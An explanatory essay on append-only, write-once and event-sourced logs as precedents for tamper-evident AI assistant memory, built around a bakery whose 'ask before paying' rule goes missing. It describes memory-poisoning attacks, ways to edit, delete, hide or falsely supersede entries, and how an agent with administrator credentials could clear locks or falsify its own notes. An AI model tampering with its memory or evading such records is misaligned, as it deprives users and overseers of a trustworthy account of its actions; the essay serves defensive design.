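# Append-only and tamper-evident logs as precedents for AI memory

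## How AI assistants keep memory, and what a log can promise

An append-only log is a record in which new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or removed. A tamper-evident log provides a weaker guarantee: someone may still alter a past entry, but anyone who checks the log properly will detect the change. Engineers have built both kinds for decades, usually where someone with access to a record might have a reason to rewrite it. Examples include write-once discs and the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

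ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep notes about a user between conversations, and software agents built on the same models keep notes about their tasks. These notes affect what the system does later, and they are easy to alter. Append-only and tamper-evident logs could help protect them, but the AI model often writes the entries itself, so an intact log may still contain mistakes or lies.

### Transcript, store and view

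A language model computes its output from its weights, the numbers fixed during training, and its context, the text it receives in the current session. An ordinary conversation adds to the context but doesn't change the weights. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the agent loses any state it built up when the session ends. An assistant can use a name in March that came up in February only if a program saves the name as text and inserts it into the March context. That program is part of the harness, the ordinary software that passes text to the model, runs its tools and stores its records.

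Three texts are easy to confuse. The transcript is the full exchange of a past session. The store holds the notes that a person or program saved from the transcript. The view is the text the harness gives the model this time.

The memory an assistant stores can differ greatly from what the model sees at the start of a session. Anthropic documents this in detail for Claude Code, a programming agent that keeps its notes on the user's own computer. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set retention period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the conversation that would have confirmed it is gone. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first. Longer notes sit in separate files that the model opens on demand. A rule on line 240 of the index therefore stays in the file but isn't loaded at the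 start. When the index nears the limit, the harness reminds the model to shorten it by merging or dropping stale entries, so the model rewrites its own notes as part of routine maintenance.

Ouyang and Hou (2026) express the same distinction in symbols in *Memlineage*, a proposed defence for agent memory. The store is a set of entries M, and for a query q the harness retrieves a limited subset R(q) ⊆ M and inserts it into the next prompt. A guarantee about M can assure a reader that the retrieved entries came out of the store unaltered, but not that the software retrieved the entry that mattered.

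### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store in late 2026

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's older memory design saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The saved memories tended to go out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which curates memories from the chat history. A new architecture followed in June 2026, and *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it updates memories as time passes to keep them relevant. This is sensible, since a note about a July trip should read differently in August, but it also means that a program routinely revises old notes in the background.

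According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, though some users can switch back to the older list of individual saved memories. The user can correct the summary, delete items from it, or select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references but leaves the source in place. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. OpenAI lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans and platforms, but does not describe one for the summary. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI also warns that the summary can omit details that ChatGPT remembers.

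Anthropic replaced Claude's older memory, a summary of the user's chats refreshed every 24 hours, with separate items. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 the company announced a version in which users can see what Claude remembers topic by topic. Claude now saves these topics during the chat, and the user can edit or delete any of them, or ask Claude to do it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the details. A full reset deletes everything and cannot be undone. In a company account, the owner cannot read or edit an employee's individual memories but can switch memory off for the whole organisation, which immediately deletes everyone's. The audit log records the owner's use of this switch but not individual members' edits. Data exports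 include the memory entries, so an organisation that exported them every week would at least have a crude history of dated snapshots to compare.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini generates "personalized insights" from the user's saved chats, and a user who wants Gemini to stop drawing on a chat has to delete it. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Users can also write standing instructions, which persist until they remove them. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to add, edit and delete these instructions. The privacy notice covers deletion and retention at length but doesn't mention a history of how an insight changed.

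Developers get a fuller record of changes than consumers do. In the memory stores that Anthropic offers for agents, every change to a memory creates an immutable version, attributed to the session that made it. Versions remain after the memory itself is deleted. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, and keeps the recent versions of a live memory for longer. Its consolidation process, also called dreaming, writes its output to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Of these products, this comes closest to an append-only log, but a developer can still redact an old version, which removes the content and keeps the record of who did what and when, or delete the entire store along with its history. The customer also has to trust Anthropic that the history is complete, since the guide describes no way to check that independently.

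The histories are thin for a decent reason. Someone who tells an assistant about an illness and then deletes the memory wants the fact gone, and a permanent log would preserve it. Redaction of the kind Anthropic gives developers is one compromise. But when a product makes deletion easy and keeps no record of it, it is hard to tell later that anything is missing.

### A memory of seven entries

Suppose an assistant does the paperwork for a small bakery and its store holds these entries, oldest first:

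- d0: "The user runs a bakery."
- d1: "Invoices arrive in the accounts inbox."
- d2: "The flour supplier is Harlow Mills."
- d3: "Do not send payments without asking me first."
- d4: "The user prefers short emails."
- d5: "The bakery closes on Mondays."
- d6: "Harlow Mills sent new bank details in October."

In November the assistant pays an invoice to the new account without asking. The baker remembers giving the instruction, opens the memory page, and finds no d3. The model may never have saved it, or may have removed it while tidying up. A background process may have merged it into something vaguer, or an employee or intruder may have deleted it. Without a history, these cases look identical to the baker and to anyone who investigates later. The transcript might settle the matter if it hasn't expired.

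Silent rewriting also creates a problem for the AI system itself. A developer may reasonably expect a fault in one session to end with that session, because each begins with a fresh context. Editable notes can carry the fault into later sessions. If the model deletes d3 on Tuesday, Wednesday's session starts without the rule, and nothing in its context shows that Tuesday's session removed it. A rule can also be lost without malice, as when a summariser condenses d3 to "likes to be consulted about payments" and so turns a prohibition into a preference. Outsiders can exploit editable notes too. Ouyang and Hou describe attacks in which hostile text enters the memory in one session and comes back in a later one as an instruction.

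Even if d3 is kept intact, the assistant may not obey it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats memory as context and that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. To block an action regardless of the model's output, it recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point. OpenAI's *Memories* similarly advises users of Codex, the company's programming agent, to keep required guidance in checked-in documents and not to make memories the only source for rules that must always apply. A careful developer would build d3 into the payment software, but many people will just tell it to the assistant and expect the assistant to keep following it.

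### Preventing a change and detecting one

Preventing a change means making the attempt fail. When a developer attaches one of Anthropic's memory stores to a session as read-only, the file system rejects any write the agent attempts. This does not stop an administrator who can edit the store by another route.

Detecting a change means that the change goes through but somebody can tell. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. Finding a different text with the same hash as d3 would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses by brute force. Finding any two texts that share a hash would take about 2¹²⁸, which is also far out of reach.

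The baker could write down the hash of d3, recompute it in November and compare the two. This works only if the first hash is stored where the editor cannot change it. If it is stored beside the entry, whoever changes the entry can also replace the hash, and the two will still match.

A program updating a memory in one of Anthropic's memory stores can send the SHA-256 hash of the content it last read, and the store then applies the update only if the stored content still has that hash. If the hashes differ, the program reads the memory again and retries. This check prevents two sessions from accidentally overwriting each other's changes. It does not protect against the company that runs the store, because the company's own servers compare the hashes.

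A digital signature links the fingerprint to an identity. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value from the data. Anyone can verify this value with the public key, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce it. In Ouyang and Hou's design, the user, the agent and each tool have their own keys. The signature on an entry covers all its other fields, including the content, the time of writing and the list of earlier entries it came from. If somebody edits d3 without the right key, verification fails.

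Signing each entry separately does not make deletions detectable. If someone deletes d3, the store holds six entries with six valid signatures, and nothing in them shows that there were once seven. Detecting a missing entry requires binding the entries to one another or to their number, and the tamper-evident designs in this field are mostly different ways of doing that.

Detection has limits that prevention does not. Someone has to keep the earlier value and check against it, and the check may happen only after the money has left the account. A hash can prove that d3 changed, but nobody can recover the old text from it. However, detection can reveal tampering by whoever runs the storage, whom no access rule on that storage can restrain.

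### Author, writer, keeper, auditor, monitor

Whether a safeguard helps depends on which of the parties handling a log entry it is meant to restrain. The author decides what the entry says, and the writer is the process that appends it to the log. The keeper stores the log and could try to alter it. An auditor checks that nobody has altered the log, and a monitor reads the entries to find wrong ones.

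The division between author and writer is clearest in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets developers store the memory themselves. Claude sends a request to create, edit, rename or delete a file, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls and returns a result. The model is the author, and the application is both writer and keeper. The application doesn't have to grant every request. It could refuse all deletions, or save the old text before each replacement, and so turn an editable memory into an append-only one without changing the model.

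Consumer assistants do little to separate the roles. The model or the user is the author, and one company runs both the writing software and the storage. The user appears to be the only monitor, relying on a settings page that may be incomplete, and an outside auditor has nothing to check.

An auditor can do the whole job by comparing hashes and verifying signatures, without understanding the entries, but monitoring requires knowing what the baker actually said.

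### Five ways to defeat d3

Someone who wants the assistant to pay without asking has at least five options.

| Attack | What the log looks like afterwards |
|---|---|
| Edit | Seven entries, but d3 now reads "Send payments without asking me." |
| Deletion | Six entries: d0, d1, d2, d4, d5, d6 |
| Truncation | Three entries: d0, d1, d2 |
| Split view | The baker sees all seven entries; the harness receives a version without d3 |
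| False addition | Eight entries: d0 to d6 unchanged, then d7, "The user has lifted the payment rule." |

Truncation has its own row because it is harder to notice than a deletion from the middle. The three remaining entries are exactly what the log contained at an earlier date, so they show no gaps or altered text. Only someone who knows the log was once longer can tell that entries are missing. A split view is even harder to notice, because each version may be flawless on its own and the fraud appears only when two readers compare what they received.

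Edit, deletion, truncation and split view are all attacks on the record. Each leaves at least one reader with a history that differs from what the writer appended, and cryptographic logs are designed to expose that kind of difference. These attacks require some control over the storage or over what it returns. The keeper has that control, and so does any model with permission to edit and delete.

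The false addition needs only the power to append, which an assistant that saves its own memories has by design. The record is still faithful, because the writer did append d7 after d6 under the right key, so an auditor who recomputes every hash from d0 to d7 will find nothing wrong. Ouyang and Hou make the corresponding point about signatures, which verify who wrote an entry but do not reveal what it was derived from. The log still helps an investigator a little, because d3 is there to read, with d7 after it. If the log also records which session produced d7, the investigator knows which conversation to ask the baker about.

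## Write-once storage

If nobody can overwrite or erase d3, attempts to edit it, delete it or cut off the end of the log fail, so nobody has to detect them afterwards. Storage with this property is called WORM, for "write once, read many". Vendors and regulators use the term for very different things, from a disc whose surface has physically changed to software running on ordinary disks. These systems differ mainly in who can still remove the restriction.

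### Paper, optical discs and magnetic disks

An intruder who takes over a computer can't erase what it has already printed. Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through the computers of a Californian laboratory in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. A write-once optical disc such as a CD-R offers similar protection, because writing changes the disc irreversibly. To remove an entry from paper or disc, someone has to go to where it is kept and destroy it or swap it for a forged copy.

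*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a method that uses hashes and secret keys to expose changes to a log. In setting out the method's limits, they mention Stoll's printer and write that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware, such as a write-once disc or a printer. Hashes and signatures are themselves data, so someone who controls the disk can erase them along with the entries. Cryptography can at most make a later check fail.

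Schneier and Kelsey also note that the problem doesn't arise if the exposed machine has a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one. The exposed machine can then send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written, and an intruder on the exposed machine can't reach the copy. This prevents deletion without special hardware, but only if the intruder doesn't also get into the trusted machine. The trusted machine's administrators can still erase its disks, so the claim that only hardware prevents deletion holds against anyone who controls the storage itself.

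Optical discs became impractical as records multiplied. *Content Immutable Storage* (Hsu, Huang and Ong, 2004), a white paper from IBM's research division, describes companies struggling to manage growing numbers of discs and to find the relevant record among them. Vendors responded with ordinary rewritable magnetic disks and software that prevents overwriting. By 2006, most modern write-once (WORM) devices worked this way, according to *Secure Deletion from Inverted Indexes on Compliance Storage* (Mitra and Winslett, 2006). Each file gets an expiry date that nobody can make earlier, and until then even the system's most privileged user can't delete the file. After that date, a cleanup program can erase it.

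The magnetic disk would accept an overwrite, so only the software in front of it prevents one. Hsu and colleagues considered this inadequate against insiders and technical experts. They wanted a small, separate component to enforce the rule, partly in custom hardware, with physical locks binding the disks to it so that no request could bypass it. IBM sold storage systems and so had a commercial interest in the criticism, but someone who can move such a disk to an ordinary computer can indeed overwrite it there.

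### Cloud object locks and file flags

Many organisations now rent their storage, and the rental company enforces the write-once rule. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a storage service called S3, which holds files as "objects" and can keep several versions of each. A customer can lock a version until a chosen date, or place a "legal hold" on it with no end date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes who can undo each kind of lock:

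| Lock | Who can lift it early | How |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Users with a special bypass permission | Add an extra header to the request |
| Compliance mode | No user, including the account's root user | No request works; deleting the whole AWS account removes the data |
| Legal hold | Any user with permission to place holds | Switch the hold off |

In governance mode, a program has to include the extra header deliberately, but Amazon's web console sends it by default. The header therefore doesn't stop an administrator with the bypass permission from accidentally deleting a protected version there. In compliance mode, an authorised user can extend the retention period but can't shorten it, and nobody can switch the version to governance mode.

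Neither mode stops a program from replacing the locked version as the current one. If a program uploads a new file under the same name, S3 makes it the current version and keeps the old one. If a program sends an ordinary delete request, S3 reports success and adds a "delete marker", which becomes the current version. Only a request to permanently delete the locked version gets an "access denied" error. The original bytes survive, but software that requests the current version won't receive them.

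These locks restrain the customer's own staff and programs. Amazon runs the disks and the software, so the customer still has to trust Amazon to enforce the lock.

The weakest common form is a flag on a file. On Linux, `chattr +a` marks a file so that programs can add to the end but can't change or delete what is already there. The administrator account, root, can remove the flag, edit the file and put the flag back, but the flag is still useful against a buggy program or an intruder without root access. Programs can also open a file in "append mode", which is weaker still because it sends that program's own writes to the end of the file but doesn't restrict other programs.

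### What the US broker-dealer rule gave up

For 25 years, the best-known legal requirement for write-once storage was Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It covers the electronic records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* dates the requirement to 1997.

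In October 2022 the SEC stopped requiring broker-dealers to use WORM storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains that they may use either WORM storage or a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when each action happened, who did it where applicable, and anything else needed to re-create the original record. Firms had to comply from May 2023.

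The industry had wanted this change for some time. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) wrote that broker-dealers had long seen little benefit in WORM records. According to Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022), the SEC had noted that many firms did their daily business on constantly updated systems. The audit-trail option lets them use those systems for their legally required records too.

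Under the amendments, a regulator can accept an altered record if someone can rebuild the original. An audit trail that meets the rule offers more than a hash because it preserves the old text, but less than a write-once disc because someone might alter the trail itself. The guide lists no requirement that firms keep the trail on write-once storage. The amendments also let a firm's own executive give the undertaking to provide records to regulators, which previously had to come from an outside party. The SEC can tolerate this partly because it can send examiners and punish firms, but users of AI assistants have no comparable examiner. Anthropic's version history for agent memories, which preserves old text for a limited time, is much closer to the audit-trail option than to write-once storage.

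The audit trail also has a gap that would matter for AI memory. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that it applies to final records, not drafts. For instance, a firm must protect its daily record of trades, but not each intermediate version of that record as trades come in. If a developer applied the same principle to an assistant that revises its summary of the user all day, the assistant could add d3 at ten in the morning and drop it at four, and the protected record for that day would not contain d3.

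### Venti: the hash as an address

In most storage systems, a location that holds d3 today can hold something else tomorrow. Quinlan and Dorward (2002), in *Venti*, describe an archive they built at Bell Labs that uses the hash of each block of data as the block's address. If someone changes a word of d3, the new text has a different hash and therefore a different address. The protocol has no way to write new contents to the old address. A reader can also detect wrong data from a server by hashing the returned block and comparing the result with the address.

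To keep track of many blocks, a program packs their addresses into further blocks, stores those in Venti too, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. A reader can find all the blocks from the root. If the bakery's seven entries were stored like this, adding a changed version of d3 would create a new block for d3, new pointer blocks above it and a new root. The other six entries would stay where they were, and the old root would still lead to the original d3.

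The scheme fails if two different blocks have the same hash. For n blocks and a hash of b bits, Quinlan and Dorward bound the probability of an accidental match by multiplying the number of pairs of blocks by the chance that any one pair matches:

p ≤ n(n − 1)/2 × 1/2ᵇ

Venti used SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes. For about 10¹⁴ blocks, or an exabyte of data, the probability that any two different blocks accidentally share a hash is below 10⁻²⁰. This bound does not cover deliberate collisions. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new system would use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

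Storage that never deletes anything can take up little extra space. Quinlan and Dorward tested this on about a decade of daily snapshots from two file servers at Bell Labs. Their system, Venti, stores identical blocks only once and compresses them, and for the newer server the entire history took only slightly more space than the current files. An assistant's notes are tiny by comparison. They also observed that a write-once policy removes the need to decide periodically what is still worth keeping. That could be an advantage for AI memory, since an assistant can lose d3 during routine tidying.

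Venti enforces its write-once rule in software, on ordinary magnetic disks. Quinlan and Dorward acknowledge that an attacker might exploit a bug in the server to delete data, perhaps on many servers at once. Addressing data by its hash doesn't prevent deletion, so they copied each filled section of the log onto removable media that the server couldn't reach.

### When a record survives but nobody can find it

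Someone who controls which root a reader uses can hide d3 without altering or deleting it, by giving the reader the root of a version that lacks d3. Almost any large store has the same weakness, because people usually look things up in an index rather than read the whole store.

Hsu and Ong (2004), in *Fossilization*, argue that write-once (WORM) storage on its own contributes almost nothing to trust, because an attacker can hide a record without changing it. In their example, two records are on write-once storage, but the index that points to them is on an ordinary disk. An attacker removes the pointer to one record, which stays intact but no longer appears in searches. Claude Code's memory has the same structure, with an index file and separate notes. A developer could lock the note that contains d3 and still lose the rule if the model dropped the line that mentions the note while shortening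 the index.

One defence is to keep the index separate from the log of blocks, as Venti does, so that an administrator can rebuild the index from the log at any time. For a store of 150 million blocks, checking the index took 2.2 hours, compared with six hours to read all the log data. This works when somebody suspects a problem and has time to look, but it's less helpful to an assistant that is about to pay an invoice.

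Hsu and Ong propose that the index should itself be write-once, and that adding a record should never affect how a search reaches earlier ones. Many ordinary indexes break this condition because they move old entries around to make room for new ones. Mitra, Hsu and Winslett worked out a version for keyword search, which Mitra and Winslett summarise. Applied to the bakery, it would work like this:

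1. The software creates a separate file for each word, on write-once storage that allows additions at the end.
2. When the assistant saves d3, the software adds the number 3 to the file for "payments" and to the file for every other word in the entry.
3. If the assistant later saves d8, "Payments go out on Fridays", the software adds 8 to the "payments" file, which now contains 3 and 8.
4. A search for "payments" reads that file from the beginning and returns both entries.

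To hide d3 from this search, an attacker would have to remove the 3, which the storage prevents. The table that maps each word to its file needs the same protection, or an attacker could redirect the search to a different file.

Giving each word its own file is slow, because a document with 250 distinct words needs 250 small writes in different places, which take about half a second at two milliseconds each. Mitra and colleagues sped this up by letting many words share a file and tagging each number with a short code for its word. With few enough files, the storage device can hold the end of every file in fast memory. In their simulations, this was 20 times faster than using a large cache without merging files, and it reduced search throughput by less than 10%.

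A permanent index makes it harder to delete records properly. After a record expires and the device erases it, the index still lists which words it contained, which may reveal what it was about. One proposed solution encrypts the record numbers in the index and destroys the key when the records expire. Mitra and Winslett show that this still leaks information, because records that expire together share a key and someone can see which words occurred somewhere in the group. A retention period that nobody can shorten may also conflict with a user's legal right to have personal data erased.

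Even a good index doesn't protect records after they leave storage. Hsu and Ong describe how someone could install an extra software component that alters records on their way to an auditor. An AI assistant's harness is in the same position, so it can find d3 in an intact index and still leave it out of the text it gives the model.

### Locking the bakery's memory

Suppose a developer stores each of the seven entries as a separate S3 object in compliance mode. If all seven were in one file instead, every addition would create a new version of the whole file, and the latest version could omit d3 without anyone breaking a lock.

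The lock stops anyone from destroying d3, so the original survives any attempt to edit, delete or truncate it. But the assistant may still act as if the attempt had succeeded. An attacker can upload "Send payments without asking me" under the same name as d3, or cover d3 with a delete marker, and a harness that reads only current versions will miss the original. The developer has to make the harness read the first version of each entry and ignore delete markers. The developer also has to choose a long enough lock period. If the assistant saved d3 in September with a 30-day lock, the lock would expire by the end of October, and anyone with ordinary permission to delete d3 could do so before the November payment.

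A lock does not prevent a split view, since the keeper still chooses what to send to each reader. It also does not prevent the false addition d7, "The user has lifted the payment rule", which the storage accepts and then protects just as it protects d3.

Hsu and Ong deliberately left this problem out. They considered record creation generally trustworthy, because businesses depend on their own records and audits can catch bad recording. They also thought that people writing a record were very unlikely to foresee how they might later profit from changing it. This is plausible for a trading firm, but much less so for an assistant's memory. An assistant that wants to finish paying an invoice, or that has just read a hostile email, can have a reason to falsify an entry as it writes it.

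The protection also depends heavily on the AI agent's credentials. Developers may give an agent administrator access because it manages their servers, and the memory may be on those servers. With root access on Linux, the agent can clear an append-only flag, remove d3 and restore the flag. With the bypass permission in S3, it can delete an entry in governance mode by adding the header or using the web console. Compliance mode would prevent the agent from deleting the entry or shortening its lock. The agent could still change the default settings so that future entries get no lock, or point the harness at a different store.

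If the AI agent's credentials also allow it to delete the AWS account, it can destroy everything at once. Hsu and Ong argue that destroying everything is a poor choice for a guilty insider, because it is obvious and invites a presumption of guilt. It's unclear whether that would deter an AI agent, but the baker would at least notice that the entire memory was gone.

A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the locked entries in a separate account and giving the agent permission only to add objects there. The agent then can't remove the lock, change the defaults or delete the account. It can still upload a new version of d3, so the harness has to keep reading the first version.

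## Event sourcing

A write-once store can keep the original d3 alongside a later replacement, but the harness still needs a rule for choosing between them. Event sourcing, a way of building software, provides one. The program saves every change as an event, never overwrites an event, and works out the present state by applying the events in order. Accountants have long kept ledgers this way. They correct a wrong figure by adding another line, and the balance is the sum of all the lines.

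### Computing the present from a list of changes

In *Event Sourcing*, Fowler (2005) explained the pattern with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program stores each ship's location and overwrites it when the ship moves. Fowler's program also records each move as an event, such as the King Roy leaving San Francisco and later arriving in Hong Kong. Keeping this log is a small gain by itself, since any program can log what it does. The important requirement is that every change to the state must come from an event, so that someone can discard the state and rebuild it from the log. If other code can change a ship's location directly, a rebuild may give the wrong location.

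The present state follows from one formula:

state(n) = apply(state(n − 1), event(n))

Here "apply" is ordinary code that takes the state so far and one event, and returns the new state. Programmers call the repeated calculation a fold. For the bakery, suppose the state is a short list of settings, blank at the start, and each entry fills in one of them:

| Entry applied | What it sets | Payment rule afterwards |
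|---|---|---|
| d0 | Business: bakery | none |
| d1 | Invoices: accounts inbox | none |
| d2 | Flour supplier: Harlow Mills | none |
| d3 | Payment rule: ask first | ask first |
| d4 | Email style: short | ask first |
| d5 | Closing day: Monday | ask first |
| d6 | Harlow Mills bank details: October version | ask first |

No entry after d3 changes the payment rule, so the current rule is "ask first". The list of settings is a view, which the software computes from the log. The computation relies on a label that identifies which setting each entry changes. If the assistant labels d3 as a change to email style, the software will compute the same wrong settings every time.

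Replaying a long log for every question would be slow, so programs save snapshots, which are copies of the state after a particular event. If a snapshot was taken after d3, the program has to apply only d4, d5 and d6. Fowler describes a system that starts each day from an overnight snapshot and, after a crash, reloads it and replays the day's events. If a snapshot is lost, the program can compute it again from the log.

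Fowler allows either the log or the current state to be the official record. For an assistant's memory, that choice determines what happens when the two disagree. If the log is official, a summary that lacks d3 is wrong, and rebuilding it from the log will fix it. If the summary is official, the assistant carries on without d3, and the log is useful only to someone investigating later.

### Correcting an entry without removing it

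Suppose a fraudster sent the new bank details in October, and the baker discovers this in mid-November. An assistant with an editable memory would delete d6, but one with an event-sourced memory adds a correction: "Withdraw d6. Harlow Mills has not changed its bank details." An entry that marks an earlier one as withdrawn but leaves it in the log is called a tombstone.

The code then has to undo the effect of d6. Fowler points out that only some events contain enough information to be reversed. A program can undo "add $10 to the account" by subtracting $10, but it can't undo "set the account to $110" without knowing the earlier balance. Most memory entries are of the second type. The simplest solution is to replay the other events from a blank state, or from a snapshot taken before d6. The result has no October bank details, and the payment rule is still "ask first".

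Fowler's sample code gives every event two dates, one for when it happened and one for when the program recorded it. An investigator looking into a payment on 5 November can therefore replay only the events recorded by that day, including d6, to see which account the assistant had on file. Replaying the whole log, including the tombstone, shows which account was actually correct. The investigator needs the first result to judge whether the assistant acted reasonably, and deleting d6 would have destroyed it.

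A tombstone leaves the withdrawn entry in the log, which is a problem if the entry was about, say, someone's illness. One workaround, called crypto-shredding, is to encrypt personal data in the log and destroy the key when the person wants the data erased. arc42's *Event sourcing*, a guide for software architects, recommends a drill to confirm that nobody can recover the data from the log, the snapshots or the views. Snapshots and views may still hold readable copies made before the key was destroyed.

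Replay also must not repeat actions outside the system. If the log contains a payment to Harlow Mills, rebuilding the state must not send the money again. Fowler solves this by routing all outside messages through a gateway, a piece of code that sends nothing during a replay. Replay can't undo outside actions either, so withdrawing d6 corrects the memory but doesn't recover any money the baker has already lost to the fraudster.

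### Replaying an agent that calls a language model

A rebuild works only if the same events always produce the same state. Fowler noted that outside information can break this. If a program looks up an exchange rate on 5 December and replays the event on 20 December, it will get a different rate, so it has to save the original rate and reuse it. Language models pose the same problem because the same prompt can produce different replies.

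Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, applies Fowler's remedy to models. The paper describes ActiveGraph, software for running AI agents in which the log is the official record and everything else is computed from it. A model call works like this:

1. The program assembles the request, which includes the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format.
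2. It computes a hash of the whole request and records the request as an event.
3. It sends the request to the model and records the response under that hash.
4. During a replay, the program assembles the request again. If the hash matches, it uses the recorded response and makes no new call.

ActiveGraph treats tool calls the same way, with a hash of the arguments. The rest of the agent's code has to behave identically every time, so it must not read the clock or generate random numbers directly. ActiveGraph doesn't enforce this while the agent runs, but a developer can check it afterwards with a "strict" replay, which reruns the code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. The default "permissive" replay reuses the recorded events and calls the model again only where a request has changed.

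Nakajima demonstrates the system by having it research three companies as potential investments. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and ended in a memo for each company. A reader can trace a claim in a memo to its source document and the model call that produced it. The demonstration uses responses recorded in advance, so it needs no live model. Its two identical runs show that replay works, but not how well the agent does research. Nakajima acknowledges this and claims no gain in task accuracy over other designs.

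The recorded requests would be the most useful part for the baker. If the assistant paid an invoice without asking, an investigator could check whether the request that led to the payment contained d3. If d3 was missing, the fault lies in the software that selected the text. Otherwise, the model received the rule and failed to follow it.

ActiveGraph can also "fork" a run by copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. The investigator could add d3 to the request and see whether the assistant now asks first. The changed request has a new hash, so this needs a new model call. One reply is weak evidence, because the model might have asked on a second try even without d3. The investigator should therefore repeat the call many times with and without d3, which requires that the same model still be available.

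Nakajima lists drawbacks of the approach. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it replays even a million-event run in full. Developers who change the event format have to convert old events. The paper also leaves open how to order events when several programs write to the log at once.

Other designs use the same pattern, including *L3M* (2026), *ESAA* (2026) and *ESAA-Conversational* (2026). Anthropic uses an append-only log in Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an earlier version ran everything in one container, a sealed-off environment for running software, and the session was lost if the container failed. The log is now stored separately so that a new harness can read it and continue from the last event.

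### OpenHands and its forgotten events

OpenHands is widely used open-source software for building programming agents. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how it saves each message, tool call and result as a separate file. To resume a conversation, OpenHands loads a settings file and replays those events.

They measured the cost on 433 recorded conversations from a benchmark of programming problems, with 39,870 events in all. Saving one event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds. The other figures were:

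| | Median conversation | Longest conversation (358 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying all events | 4.1 ms | 18.9 ms |
| Recovering from a crash | 7.4 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage | 380 KB | 3.4 MB |

According to the paper's text, crash recovery takes under 20 milliseconds even for the longest conversation. That matches the time for replay alone. Full recovery, which also searches for actions that never got a result, took 32.1 milliseconds. Both are much shorter than a model call, which typically takes one to 30 seconds. If replay time grows in proportion to the number of events, replaying a million would take about a minute, so an assistant's notes about one person would hardly need snapshots.

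OpenHands doesn't keep everything in the log, however. Its settings file is rewritable and includes the policy on when the agent must ask the user before acting, which is the nearest thing in the system to d3. The log has an event type for settings changes, but the software loads the settings from the file when it resumes. A developer who wanted the full benefit of event sourcing for a payment rule would have to compute that policy from the log too.

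Long conversations bring a different problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so OpenHands replaces older events with a summary when the history gets too long. It does this without touching the log:

1. A model writes a summary of events from the middle of the conversation.
2. The software adds the summary to the log as a new event, together with a list of the events it replaces, which OpenHands calls "forgotten".
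3. Before the next model call, the software builds a view that leaves out the forgotten events and includes the summary.

According to the OpenHands documentation, by default this starts at 120 events and the first four always stay word for word. If the bakery's entries were the first events in a conversation, d3 would be the fourth and would be kept. If one more event came before them, such as the system prompt that sets up the agent, d3 would be fifth and would be kept only if the summary included it.

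OpenHands' *Events* describes the log as the agent's memory. This is fair from an investigator's perspective, because the log still contains all the forgotten events, but the model works from the view, which omits them.

### When the log is intact and the view is wrong

Anthropic makes this distinction for Managed Agents. The harness may transform events in any way before passing them to the model, and the service guarantees only that the log is durable and available. There are therefore several ways d3 can be missing from the model's input while still being in the log.

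The code that computes the view may have changed. Suppose the baker later adds "Payments go out on Fridays", and the original code stores this as a payment day, separate from the payment rule. A developer then simplifies the code so that each topic has one setting and the latest entry replaces the previous one. After the next rebuild, the setting for payments is "Fridays" and "ask first" is missing from the view, even though nobody has altered the log.

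New code can also make reconstructions of old states inaccurate. If the investigator replays the log up to 5 November with December's code, the result may be a state the assistant never had. Fowler speculatively suggests recording changes to the processing code as events. ActiveGraph partly does this. Its demonstration log opens with the name and version number of the code package that produced it, though the version number helps only if somebody has kept that version of the code.

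However, event sourcing lets a developer fix a bug in the code and replay the log to correct every affected setting. A system that stored only the settings could not recover the lost values.

A view can also be out of date. If the harness loads a snapshot taken after d2 and doesn't apply the later entries, the assistant has no payment rule. The same thing can happen if a background program updates the view once an hour and an invoice arrives five minutes after the baker gives the instruction. Fowler warned that systems reading from a shared event stream may lag behind, and arc42 recommends an alert based on the age of the oldest event still waiting. A stricter safeguard would be to store the number of the last applied entry with the view and block payments until it matches the number of the last entry in the log.

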